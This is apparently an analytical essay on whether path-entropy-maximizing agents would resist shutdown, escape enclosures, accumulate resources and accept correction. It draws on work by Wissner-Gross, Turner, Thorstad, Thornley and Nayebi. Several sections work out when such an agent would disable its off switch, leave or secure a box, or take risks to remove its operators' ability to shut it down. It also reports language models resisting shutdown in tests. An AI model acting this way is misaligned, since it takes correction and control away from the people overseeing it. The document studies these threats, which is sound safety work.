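A machine also has no reason to resist a shutdown that it can't foresee or that is too far ahead to count. The 2013 definition sets a sharp cutoff at the time horizon. If the horizon is an hour and an operator will press the switch tomorrow, every path in the calculation ends before the press, so the switch affects neither path entropy nor the force. Wissner-Gross and Freer note that the force vanishes as the horizon shrinks to zero.

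While the press lies beyond the horizon, raising the causal path temperature has no effect, because it only multiplies a difference in path entropy that is zero. Once the press falls within the horizon, a low temperature may produce enough force to move the machine away from the switch but not enough to hold a heavy lever in place, for example. The maximum occupancy principle has no comparable setting for an agent that values only its own choices, because changing α scales all its values equally and leaves its behavior unchanged.

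Discounting makes the cutoff gradual. Suppose a timer will switch off the machine that has four free moves after $T$ steps, and the machine can cancel it only now. At γ = 0.99, leaving the timer alone reduces the machine's discounted path entropy by 0.99<sup>T</sup> × 139 nats.

| Steps until shutdown | Path entropy lost | Chance of leaving the timer alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 51 nats | 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> |
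| 300 | 6.8 nats | 1 in 900 |
| 500 | 0.9 nats | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.006 nats | just under 50% |

The usual rule of thumb gives this machine an effective horizon of about 100 steps, yet it still almost always cancels a shutdown 300 steps away. At 1,000 steps it is practically indifferent, but only if it has to decide now. If it can cancel the timer at any point, it can wait until the shutdown is close and cancel it then. A distant switch will keep working only if the machine can no longer reach it, or if disabling it takes longer than the machine can look ahead.

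The 2013 force also vanishes in a fully deterministic world. If neither the system nor its surroundings involve chance, each starting state leads to exactly one path. Path entropy is then zero everywhere, so no force steers the machine away from a shutdown switch, even if someone will press it in a minute. This doesn't happen to an agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle, because it creates randomness by varying its own actions.

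The force also vanishes when the dynamics are translationally symmetric, meaning that moving the system to a different starting point gives the same paths, only shifted. The force depends on differences between neighboring states, so a shutdown that reduces path entropy by the same amount everywhere produces none. The force could push a machine away from a wall switch that a person can reach only in one corner, but not from a radio signal that works equally well all over the building. If the machine could shield its antenna, however, the states with and without the shield would differ, and the force would return.

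Kappen argues that the force disappears much more often than Wissner-Gross and Freer allow. If time runs in steps and the random pushes are equally strong in every state, each step adds the same entropy wherever the system is. The total is then the same from every starting point, so there is no direction in which it rises. Kappen says the particle in the box and the cart with the pole both meet these conditions, so the theory can't explain their behavior. Bouncing off the walls doesn't change the entropy, because an elastic collision only mirrors a path. The argument may not apply to the puzzles with the discs if some of the moving parts are hidden from the calculation.

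This criticism weakens the simulations as evidence more than it weakens the argument about off switches. Kappen accepts that path entropy could vary from place to place if the walls absorbed the particle instead of reflecting it, and a permanent shutdown acts like an absorbing wall. Switching off the motors might also stop the random pushes, and the noise would then no longer be equal in every state. In either case the force need not be zero, but its direction would depend on the value the modeler gives to being off, as the continuous case shows.

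A machine that learns from its own experience may also overlook the switch because it has only observed the world while alive. Martin and colleagues prove that this happens to AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. As AIXI gains experience, its estimate of the chance of dying on its present course approaches zero, whatever the true risk. It can still assign a high chance of death to actions it has never tried. After years without a shutdown, a path-entropy maximizer that learned in the same way might treat the operator's switch as harmless and not try to disable it, while still avoiding a cliff it has never gone near.

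## Whether a large enough enclosure would satisfy the agent

Operators who can't count on a machine to accept shutdown might confine it to an enclosure instead. In predicting that AIs would resist being boxed, Wissner-Gross assumes that a box holds fewer paths than the world outside it. That is true of a small box but may not be true of a very large one, and the outside world matters to a path-entropy maximizer only for the paths it offers.

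### The particle and the pogo stick

The evidence that such agents try to escape comes from two simulations. One is Wissner-Gross and Freer's particle, which moved to the center of a box that had no outside in their model. (By Kappen's argument, no force should have acted on it at all.)

If anything, the result suggests that the particle would not leave the enclosure. A door would be in a wall, and the force pushes the particle away from walls. If random motion rarely led through the door within the time horizon, the particle would presumably stay near the middle, however much space lay beyond the door.

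Wissner-Gross told io9 that an earlier version of the balancing experiment used an agent on a pogo stick, which could "break" the simulation by pushing up and down repeatedly in a specific way. He compared this to an AI trying to get out of a box to gain more freedom of action. This is an anecdote, since the interview doesn't explain what broke and the 2013 physics paper doesn't include the experiment.

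A numerical error is one plausible explanation. The method calculates the force by running the simulation forward, so if some bounces sent the pogo stick into positions the program should have ruled out, paths through those positions would be counted too. The force would then push toward them, even though nothing in the model represented a world outside. This would still be a reason for caution, because real enclosures also have flaws, but it suggests that the agent uses whatever paths its model contains rather than that it prefers being outside.

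### Dreamland

Thorstad objects to Turner and colleagues' theorems by describing an enclosure that should attract most agents. The example modifies their graph, which has a junction, a shutdown state and two rooms, by replacing the shutdown state with a large network called Dreamland. Each state in Dreamland leads to every other in one step, but none leads out. The states are harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

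If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem about keeping options open then implies that, whatever the discount factor, most reward functions would lead the agent to go to Dreamland and stay there forever. The same method of counting reward functions showed that most of them lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two bad choices. They can accept the result, but then designers could easily fix the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep are much alike and value the whole network about as much as it values being off. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but defenders who make it give up the counting argument. If an agent can treat a thousand similar states as one, the fact that shutdown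 is only one state is no longer much evidence that the agent will avoid it.

The second reply doesn't work for a path-entropy maximizer. If counting the first sheep and counting the second are different actions, a free choice between them adds ln 2 nats, as much as a free choice between two careers. The similarity of the sheep doesn't reduce that amount, because the agent doesn't value actions for what they achieve. Anyone who predicts the agent's behavior by counting its options therefore has to accept that a large enough Dreamland would attract it.

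A path-entropy maximizer would also be drawn to Dreamland more reliably than an ordinary agent. Suppose the only alternative is the right room, which has two states, and the agent can stay in any state. If Dreamland has four states, a far-sighted agent with uniform random rewards goes there two-thirds of the time, because four of the six states where it could settle are in Dreamland. By the calculation below, a path-entropy maximizer with γ = 0.9 that values only action entropy goes there 99.8% of the time.

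### How many choices an enclosure needs

Suppose a machine chooses once, and for good, between an enclosure with $N$ actions at every step and an outside world with $n$. With α = 1 and β = 0, the enclosure is worth ln $N$/(1 − γ) and the outside ln $n$/(1 − γ). The value equation then gives

$$P(\text{enter}) = \frac{N^k}{N^k + n^k}, \qquad k = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} .$$

This is the earlier formula for the off switch with an enclosure in place of shutdown. Setting $N$ = 1 turns it back into the off switch. With four actions outside, the chance of entering is:

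| Actions inside | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 43% | 7% | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 88% | all but 1 in 4 billion |
| 8 | 67% | 99.8% | all but 1 in 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> |

More foresight makes the agent more sensitive to small differences between the number of actions available inside and outside the enclosure, whichever is larger, so it does not in itself favor escape. Only the ratio of $N$ to $n$ matters, so if the outside offers a million actions, the enclosure needs somewhat more than a million. At γ = 0.99, offering 5% more actions than the outside brings the chance of refusal below 1%.

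Floor space alone matters less than one might expect. In Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' four-room world, a wall costs the agent some of its nine moves only when the agent is right beside it. If hunger plays no part, the highest long-run path entropy per step in a square room with sides of $L$ squares is

$$2\ln\!\left(1 + 2\cos\frac{\pi}{L+1}\right),$$

compared with ln 9, or 2.197 nats, on an endless floor. A five-by-five room gives 2.010 nats and a hundred-by-hundred room gives 2.197, the same as the endless floor to three decimal places. At γ = 0.99, an agent at the center of the small room would lose about 18 nats by staying there forever, so it would almost certainly leave for the endless floor if it could. In the large room it would lose less than 0.07 nats, and it would choose the endless floor at most 52% of the time.

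### Held without a lock

The room formula relies on a result from physics. *Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2008) studies a walker that moves around a network so that all paths of the same length between the same two points are equally likely. The paper shows that no other way of moving has a higher entropy per step. That entropy is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, the table that records which places connect to which. If each action leads to a different place and only action entropy counts, the maximum occupancy policy approaches this walk as γ approaches 1.

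Burda and colleagues took a 40-by-40 grid whose opposite edges join up and removed a small fraction of its links at random. An ordinary random walker spends three quarters as much time at a place with a missing link as at an intact one. But once enough links were missing, the entropy-maximizing walker spent nearly all its time in the largest roughly circular region with no missing links.

An entropy barrier kept the walker in this region even though there were no walls around it, meaning that the ways out led through places with fewer choices. Ochab (2012), in *Maximal Entropy Random Walk*, found a similar effect on ladder-shaped networks with damaged stretches. The time the walk needed to settle into its long-run pattern grew exponentially with the size of the damage, because the walker got trapped in the intact part. Ochab compares its escape to a quantum particle tunneling through a barrier.

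So a rich enclosure might hold a path-entropy maximizer even with its door open, if the land around it offered little choice for a long way. But Burda and colleagues describe a walker that settles in a fairly large intact region for a while, then moves to successively larger ones until it reaches the largest. This implies that if only its richness kept the agent inside, the enclosure would have to remain the best place the agent could reach.

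### Whether noise could hold the agent

An agent that also values state entropy may not need choices. If every step in the enclosure has $m$ equally likely outcomes whatever the agent does, the noise adds β ln $m$ nats per step to its score. With α = 1, this has the same effect as multiplying the number of actions by $m^β$. At β = 0.3, ten fair coin tosses per step add as much as a free choice among eight actions. An agent with those coin tosses and only one available action would therefore score higher than an agent with four actions and no noise.

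Researchers call a version of this the noisy TV problem, in which an agent that seeks the unpredictable gets stuck watching static. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues accept that this could happen to some of their agents, and note that people also prefer noisy TVs under certain conditions.

In Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' four-room world, the noisy room was a spatial version of the problem. It attracted agents with a larger β, but more far-sighted agents spent less time there, even though a single visit to a food source filled their energy store. The researchers add that such noise could represent the agent's uncertainty about a place as well as real randomness in it.

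Their other experiments suggest that noise stops being attractive when it threatens the agent's survival. In one, a cart balanced a pole on a track where pushes sometimes failed in the right half. With β = 1, the cart spent the most time in that half when the failure rate was intermediate, whereas with β = 0 it spent less time there as the failure rate rose. Similarly, the simulated four-legged robot moved toward the noisy half of its world as β increased, but tended to avoid that half when the noise was strong enough to make the robot fall.

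In all three experiments, the noise interfered with the agent's movements. A screen showing random pictures wouldn't, so it might keep even a far-sighted agent inside if the agent had a secure supply of energy. But the screen would have to provide more noise than the agent could get elsewhere. If the agent could watch the same screen outside, or toss its own coins, the noise would add the same amount of entropy in both places and give it no reason to stay. If a program generated the pictures and the agent worked out how, it could predict them, and their state entropy would fall to zero.

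### Which actions count as different

Dreamland has a similar weakness, because an agent that can count sheep inside might also be able to count them outside. Suppose Dreamland offers a choice of five sheep and the outside offers four moves. If the agent can move and count at the same time, it has 20 combinations outside and only five in Dreamland. At γ = 0.9, its chance of entering drops from 88% to 1 in 262,145. Thorstad rules this out by placing the sheep only in Dreamland in his graph, but operators would need to offer something the agent couldn't take outside, such as access to a much larger computer.

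The numbers also depend on which differences the machine registers. Turner's post *MDPs are not subjective* considers an objection of this kind to the power-seeking theorems, that the "game over" state in Pac-Man is perhaps an enormous number of states that look alike. Turner answers that the agent's encoding of its observations and actions determines the count, not the observer. If the encoding did distinguish that many ways of losing, optimal agents would tend to die immediately. By the same standard, Dreamland works only if the machine's encoding distinguishes the sheep.

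Finer distinctions among states aren't enough to satisfy an agent with β = 0. The post discusses a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. Including the blog in the state description makes every history a different state and makes the POWER of all states equal. Action entropy doesn't change, because keeping a record doesn't give the student any more actions to choose from.

Finer distinctions among actions can increase path entropy. If the encoding lists a thousand buttons as separate actions, choosing uniformly among them adds 6.9 nats per step, even if none of the buttons does anything. A designer could then satisfy the agent with a panel of dead buttons. If the encoding merges actions that have the same effect, the panel adds no entropy.

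The size of the enclosure would hardly matter to some agents. Suppose a robot always chooses from the same hundred motor commands, and a command counts even if it only pushes the robot against a wall. The robot then has the same action entropy in a closet as in a city, so it would be indifferent between them if it were equally safe in both.

### Power and operators

The agent usually wouldn't be equally safe inside Dreamland and outside it. The computer that runs Dreamland needs electricity, and someone outside can unplug it. Similarly, the mouse in Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' cat-and-mouse simulation was safe from the cat at home but had to go out to eat.

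For a path-entropy maximizer, a reliable supply of food or power can matter more than the number of choices. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that an agent might prefer a room where it can count on finding food to one with more actions and more random outcomes. An enclosure with its own power source would therefore give the agent less reason to leave.

The longer the agent's horizon, the safer the enclosure has to be for the agent to prefer it. Suppose the agent has five actions inside and four outside, and the outside is safe but the enclosure has a fixed chance per step of failing permanently. At γ = 0.9, the enclosure is the better choice only if that chance is below about 1 in 56. The limit falls to about 1 in 615 at γ = 0.99 and about 1 in 6,200 at γ = 0.999. A longer horizon makes the agent more willing to enter a richer enclosure that cannot fail, but if the enclosure can fail,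 an agent with a long enough horizon will stay outside.

The agent may delay entering the enclosure if it can remove the risk of failure first. Suppose the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 per step and γ = 0.99. Entering at once is worth 146 nats, compared with 139 nats for staying outside forever. If the agent could make the enclosure completely safe beforehand, entering would be worth 161 nats. It would delay entering for up to 104 steps to do this if it kept its four free moves in the meantime, or for up to nine steps if the work left it no choice of action.

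The machine's actions during those steps would depend on where the risk comes from. It could guard against a power cut by installing a battery. If the operators might delete the enclosure, the machine would have to persuade them not to or take away their ability to do it.

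## Whether gathering resources must come at others' expense

A machine can gain a resource without harming anyone, as when it installs a battery in its enclosure, or at others' expense, as when it takes a town's only generator. People who worry about path-entropy maximizers often claim together that such an agent will seek some resources, that it will always seek more, and that it will take them from people. The survival experiments support the first claim, since agents with a limited energy store go and find food. The second claim depends on how fast path entropy grows with what the agent owns, and the third depends on how other people affect the agent's future paths.

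### What another option is worth

An agent with $n$ equally good actions at every step has an action entropy of ln $n$ per step, so doubling $n$ adds ln 2 per step. At γ = 0.99, this comes to about 69 nats in total, whether the agent goes from four actions to eight or from one million to two million. One extra action adds 0.22 nats per step for an agent with four, but only about a millionth of a nat for an agent with a million.

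The logarithm also limits how much any state can be worth. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, when action and state entropy count equally, a state's value is at most ln(|A||S|)/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. Multiplying the number of states by a trillion raises this limit by only 27.6 nats per step.

An illustrative gamble shows how much this restrains the agent. A machine with $n$ options can try to get $m$ options, but the attempt ends in permanent shutdown with probability $p$. With only action entropy counted, staying put is worth ln $n$/(1 − γ) and the attempt is worth (1 − $p$) ln $m$/(1 − γ). The attempt pays only if

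$$p < 1 - \frac{\ln n}{\ln m} .$$

| Options now | Options after success | Highest risk of shutdown worth taking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% |

An agent that maximizes path entropy would accept a 50% risk of shutdown only if success squared its number of options. An agent that valued options in proportion to their number would accept that risk for any doubling, and a 99.9% risk to go from a thousand options to a million. The discount factor cancels out, so looking further ahead does not make the entropy maximizer accept more risk.

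A machine with more foresight will work longer to gain options. Suppose that going from one million options to two million requires several steps in which the machine has no choice of action. It will accept up to four such steps if γ = 0.99, and up to 48 if γ = 0.999.

But none of this implies that the machine will ever have enough. If it is far-sighted, it will almost always double its options when it can do so safely and without giving anything up, however many it already has. So the second claim holds for resources the machine can get without giving anything up, and weakens as the machine has more to lose.

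### Options and resources are different things

The logarithm applies to the number of options, and a resource can multiply that number. A machine that controls ten robots, each with four moves, has 4<sup>10</sup> combined moves, slightly more than a million. An eleventh robot multiplies that number by four and so adds ln 4 nats of entropy per step, as much as the first robot did.

Returns don't diminish for resources that the machine can use independently and at the same time. Going from one million options to two million is equivalent to gaining half a robot. Going from ten robots to twenty squares the number of options, so the machine would accept up to a 50% risk of shutdown to make that gain. But it accepts less risk for each additional robot as it acquires more, from 9% for the eleventh to 1% for the hundred-and-first, because it would lose all the robots it has if the attempt failed.

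Other resources add options more slowly. If money only lets the machine pick one item from a catalogue, and doubling the money doubles the catalogue's length, each further sum of the same size adds less path entropy. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that causal entropy could provide a physical definition of wealth. Two purchases at the same price could then add very different amounts of wealth, depending on whether their uses combine.

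### Why the simulated agents stop eating

Agents in the published experiments stop gathering. In the four-room world of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, food adds no energy once the agent's store is full. Their simulated four-legged robot wandered off after reaching its food. It started with 200 units of energy, could hold 400, and gained 25 whenever it came close enough to the food.

This is weak evidence of moderation, because the modelers fixed the size of the store. The agents could not build a bigger one, carry food away or fence off a source, and no other agent competed with them for the food.

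With no cap, the answer would depend on the resource. If fuel only keeps the machine running, each extra unit adds less, because the machine discounts later steps more heavily. With four free moves, γ = 0.99 and no chance of refueling, 100 steps' worth of fuel gives the machine 88 nats, 500 steps' worth gives 137.7, and an endless supply gives 138.6. A machine with a 500-step tank would keep topping it up but would gain almost nothing from a second tank. Extra robots would not lose their value in this way.

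### Two disks and a rope

The best-known evidence that path-entropy maximizers can cooperate is a puzzle in Wissner-Gross and Freer's 2013 paper. They based it on experiments in which two chimpanzees, rooks or elephants have to pull both ends of a rope at the same time to bring an object within reach.

Two disks represent the animals, each in its own compartment with a light "handle" disk. A string joins the handles and winds around a horizontal bar, which can move up and down and carries a target disk that neither animal can reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that pulling both ends at once moves the target far more strongly than pulling one end or pulling at different times. They also started the animal disks at uneven positions. If one began to push too early, the string would slide out of the other's reach.

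A separate causal entropic force acted on each disk. The disks first lined up, then pushed down on their handles together. The target came down to the compartments, and both disks began to knock it around. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that cooperating gave the disks the greatest diversity of paths, since the target added movements that neither could have had otherwise.

The puzzle shows that cooperation can arise without a social goal, but its design gives the disks few alternatives. Walls keep them apart, so neither can take the other's handle. Neither can get the target alone, and both can manipulate it afterward. The disks may also have shared an objective, since causal path entropy covers the whole system. If the calculation for each disk included its partner, keeping the partner's paths open counted directly toward what each disk maximized. A machine whose calculation covers only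 its own actions would lack that incentive.

The same paper describes agents driven by causal entropic forces as "competing to consume future histories", much as living things compete for materials. In the io9 interview, Wissner-Gross reconciled the two pictures by saying that competition between artificial agents is not inevitable and depends on the details of the system. Cooperation should emerge by itself if it gains more future possibilities than competition. This is surely right, but it follows from the definition of the agent and leaves open how often cooperation will gain more.

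When asked how friendly such an AI would be, Wissner-Gross offered finance as a clue. Specialized programs that outperform people already did most trading by volume. These programs compete with each other for scarce resources and, especially at high frequencies, have become more separate from the human economy, because events on slower human timescales hardly affect their success. They maximize profit rather than future path entropy, so they are only an analogy, but the analogy suggests that such AIs would be indifferent to people and compete with each other.

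Whether one agent gains at another's expense may depend as much on their relative strength as on the task. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, studied agents that each maximize their own empowerment and treat other agents' actions as interference. Two mechanically joined agents cooperated if their strengths were similar, but one came to dominate the other if they were unequal. In a simulated flock of 125, the agents split into two bands heading in opposite directions, whereas the standard flocking model settles on one heading. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes earlier work in which populations of causal path entropy maximizers also arranged themselves into spatial patterns, but such patterns don't determine who gets a scarce resource. If Shah and colleagues' result carries over from empowerment to path entropy,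 a machine much stronger than the people around it would probably come to dominate them.

### An agent and its pet

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues studied a case where one agent controls another's freedom. An agent and its pet move around a five-by-five arena with a fence down the middle column. The agent can cross the fence at any time, but the pet can cross only when it is open. A lever in one corner opens and closes the fence, and only the agent can use it. The pet moves at random to any neighboring square it can reach, or stays where it is. Neither the agent nor the pet needs food or can die.

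The pet's position is part of the state, so with α fixed at 1, a larger β rewards the agent more for unpredictability in the pet's movements. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran 70 simulations of 2,000 steps at each of several values of β from 0 to 1. At β = 0, the fence was open about half the time, and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it started. As β rose, the agent left the fence open for longer, and at β = 1 the fence was almost always open.

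They call this a basic form of altruism, because the agent gives up some use of its lever so that the pet can roam. The sacrifice is small, since the lever only adds a fifth action to the four otherwise available in that corner, which is worth at most 0.22 nats on each step the agent spends there. By a separate calculation, the pet's random walk produces about 1.95 nats per step with the fence open and 1.67 with it closed, so at β = 1 an open fence gives the agent about 0.28 nats more on every step.

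The agent here values unpredictability, which is only loosely related to freedom. A pet that went through the open fence to walk the same route every day would add no state entropy, while an erratic animal in a cage would add some.

The pet is also harmless, and the agent would not free it if it posed much danger. Suppose an agent has four moves, γ = 0.99 and β = 1, and its pet could permanently shut it down when loose but not when penned in. If shutdown has a value of zero, the agent does better by opening the fence only if the pet's chance of shutting it down is below about 1 in 1,100 per step.

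At β = 0, the usual setting, the result is less reassuring. The agent used the lever because it was something to do, without intending to confine the pet or let it out.

### Resources that only other people can use

A commenter in *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, a 2013 LessWrong forum discussion of the physics paper, argued that evolved organisms can be expected to destroy resources that only unrelated agents can use, out of spite, if they lose little by doing so. The commenter thought that maximizing entropy fits this behavior more clearly than maximizing power does.

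The remark seems to rely on thermodynamic entropy, which increases when someone burns a barn. Another participant in the thread warned against confusing it with causal path entropy. An agent that counts only its own actions gains nothing from destroying a resource it could never use, unless other people might use that resource against it.

But the machine may still destroy things when it gains nothing by doing so. Suppose a machine has four ordinary moves and a button that burns down a stranger's barn, with no consequences for the machine. An agent with an ordinary task would have no reason to press the button. For this machine, all five actions lead to equally good futures, so the best policy at β = 0 gives each a probability of 1/5, and the barn has an 11% chance of lasting ten steps. If the button disappears after one use, the machine has a reason to save it for later, but at γ = 0.99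 it still presses the button with a probability of about 2.3% per step, and the barn lasts 43 steps on average.

People can also lose options when an agent is trying to help somebody else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. They trained the assistant to raise the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions.

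The assistant got no credit for the bystander's options, though nothing in its objective opposed the bystander. In a small space, a box that the assistant moves out of one person's way can end up in another's. With the same layouts, the rate of harm changed a lot with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues measured empowerment, and their assistant served a person. A path-entropy maximizer with β = 0 gets credit only for its own options, so everyone around it is in the bystander's position.

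### People who can reach the switch

Most people also matter to the machine because they could switch it off or help someone who would. Gallow considers the argument that this makes people a threat to an agent's later choices, and that the agent would therefore have more choices in a future without them. Bostrom adds that people consist of physical resources.

The arithmetic of this threat differs from that of gain. Let the operators have a chance $q$ per step of switching the machine off for good, and let the machine make one attempt to end that risk, with a probability $p$ of failing and being shut down. If success leaves its options unchanged, the attempt pays when

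$$p < \frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma+\gamma q} .$$

This formula doesn't depend on the number of options. With $q$ at 1 in 1,000, the machine would accept a risk of up to 0.9% at γ = 0.9, 9% at γ = 0.99 and 50% at γ = 0.999. Already having many options makes a machine less willing to take risks to gain more, but no less willing to take risks for its own safety, and a machine that looks further ahead is much more willing to take risks for safety. The formula covers mild measures, such as quietly disabling the switch, as well as violent ones. The machine would presumably choose whichever was least likely to fail.

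The predator experiment doesn't test this choice, because the mouse had no action that would trap or injure the cat.

Gallow replies that a future without people might contain fewer decisions, because other agents who deliberate tend to force more decisions on us. This works well for Gallow's Sia, which leans toward plans with many decisions. It needs some adjustment for a path-entropy maximizer, which in the usual model makes a decision at every step whether or not other agents are present. People help such an agent only if they add to the options available at each step, for instance by trading with it, answering its questions or repairing its parts.

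The more options the machine has on its own, the more people have to add. One extra move, provided by its operators' maintenance, was enough for the machine with four moves. With the same γ of 0.99 and shutdown risk of 1 in 1,000 per step, a machine with a million options does better with people around only if they bring the total to about 3.9 million. People could do that if what they add can be combined with everything else the machine does, as a conversation might be, but a fixed list of extra services would soon be too short as the machine's own options grew.

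*Empowerment (2013)*, an introduction to that measure, describes a simulation that gives Gallow's point some support. Agents on a grid could sense only how many others lay in each direction, and each agent's behavior had evolved to maximize its own empowerment. An agent's readings never changed when it was far from the others, and it had no room to move in a crowd, so the agents formed structures that kept them close together but not packed. But they had only one another to sense, so being near others was far more valuable to them than it would be to a machine that could act on the rest of the world.

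## Whether a path-entropy maximizer could accept correction

A path-entropy maximizer may leave its operators in charge, but only while they add more future paths than they could remove. People who want to correct a machine need it to cooperate even when the correction would greatly reduce its future path entropy.

### What correction requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe a corrigible agent as one that:

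- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the damage;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

Soares and colleagues then take the simpler case of an agent with a shutdown button and turn these ideas into conditions on its utility function. The function must give the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button. It must give the agent no reason to prevent the press and no reason to cause it. Any agents that the agent builds must also obey shutdown commands, and the original agent should otherwise pursue its normal goal. None of the proposals they examined met all five conditions.

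*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) addresses the narrower problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent could meet all three requirements and still leave a broken button unrepaired.

Thornley proves three theorems about why it is hard to make an agent accept correction. Roughly, an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference one way or the other, and patient agents will make sacrifices to get their way. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice. A path-entropy maximizer follows the same pattern. Suppose one with four moves per step faces a 5% chance that its operators will switch it off for good at the next step, and no risk after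 that. At γ = 0.99, it would give up all choice of moves for up to five steps to remove that chance, and at γ = 0.999, for up to 51 steps.

Strictly speaking, the theorems don't cover such a machine. They assume that an agent indifferent between two outcomes is also indifferent to any gamble between them. But if a machine weighs action entropy and state entropy equally, each of two fixed futures has zero value to it, while a fair coin toss between them has a value of ln 2 nats. Thornley notes that an agent must violate at least one of the assumptions for us to be sure it won't interfere with its shutdown button. Violating one isn't enough, since this machine does so and still has an incentive to stay on.

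Programmers more often want to change what a machine does than to shut it down. If they replaced path entropy with a task that the machine would carry out in one best way, its actions would have no variety, so with β = 0 it would value this change at zero, as it does shutdown. A milder change might leave it choosing evenly between two moves instead of four. At γ = 0.99, this would reduce its value from 139 nats to 69, and in a single choice between accepting and resisting, the machine would accept about once in 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> decisions. It would almost certainly accept an upgrade that gave it a fifth move. These results assume that the machine counts the altered machine's choices as its own. Whether it accepts a correction depends on how much variety the correction leaves, which has little to do with whether the machine was making a mistake.

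People might be able to stop an agent simply by asking. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that a dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. An agent might likewise comply because it cares about people's wishes, or because it takes the request as evidence that carrying on would cause harm. Requests work on some language models. In Schlatter and colleagues' tests, as Thorstad reports them, the three most capable models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

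A request to accept correction doesn't by itself give a path-entropy maximizer a reason to comply. The maximizer doesn't care about people's wishes, and it is certain of its objective, so it can't conclude that its operators know better what it should maximize. It learns from the request mainly that someone may be about to shut it down.

### A no-go result for single rewards

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that the trouble is more general and affects any agent that maximizes one stream of rewards. The setting is a finite Markov decision process in which the agent may see only part of the state. Its reward $R(s,a)$ depends on the state and the action, and γ is below 1. Nayebi adds three things to this world:

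- an action OFF that leads to an absorbing state with zero reward;
- an action REWIRE that permanently replaces every later reward with a constant $\bar r$, more than twice the largest genuine reward;
- some catastrophic states that people regard as terrible but that give the agent a positive reward.

In Nayebi's proof, OFF has a value of zero, so the agent won't choose it when continuing is worth more. REWIRE yields $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than the agent can earn without rewiring. To cover catastrophes, Nayebi constructs a world in which the agent can reach a very valuable state only by passing through a catastrophic one, and the best policy does so. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every world that contains these elements.

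The proposition rules out a guarantee for the whole class of worlds, but the agent could still behave well in a particular one. The result also depends heavily on its assumptions, especially that the agent judges rewiring by the rewards it will receive afterward rather than by its current reward function. OFF is one of the agent's own actions, so this part of the proof shows that the agent won't switch itself off, not that it would stop a person from doing so.

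As stated, the proposition covers only part of path entropy. State entropy depends only on the state and the action, so the proposition applies to an agent that values nothing else. It does not apply to action entropy, which depends on the agent's whole policy, so no function $R(s,a)$ can capture it. For the same reason, Turner and colleagues' theorems did not cover action entropy.

The gap is easy to close by treating each probability distribution over moves as a single action and rounding the probabilities so that there are finitely many distributions. Action entropy then becomes an ordinary reward for choosing a distribution. The result about OFF changes from "never" to "almost never" because the best distribution gives OFF a small probability, as the compliance formula also implies.

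The other two parts carry over with some adjustment. A path-entropy maximizer that computes its own entropy gains nothing by overwriting a stored number, but if its objective counts every command on a list, it could lengthen the list. A machine with four real moves could add 13 commands that do nothing and reach ln 17, or 2.83 nats per step, more than twice the maximum of 1.39 from its real moves alone. The assumption about catastrophes fits path entropy well, since with β = 0 any state in which the machine still has a choice can give it a positive score, whatever has happened to everyone else.

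### Paying for the loss

One of the earliest proposals for getting an AI to accept correction is to compensate it for what it loses. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong therefore considers making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

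Soares and colleagues study a version in which the agent takes an action $a$, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent then acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets its normal utility $U_N$. If somebody does, it gets a utility $U_S$ that favors shutting down, plus a correction

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \,|\, \text{not pressed}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \,|\, \text{pressed}; a] .$$

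This makes the two cases equally good in expectation, so the agent has no incentive to change the probability of a press. After a press, it follows $U_S$ and shuts down.

For a path-entropy maximizer with four moves and γ = 0.99, the designer would have to credit the switched-off state with 139 nats to make complying and resisting equally good. The machine would then comply half the time. Soares and colleagues' agent avoids this problem because it maximizes $U_S$ once the button is pressed. To do the same, a path-entropy maximizer would have to stop maximizing path entropy after the press.

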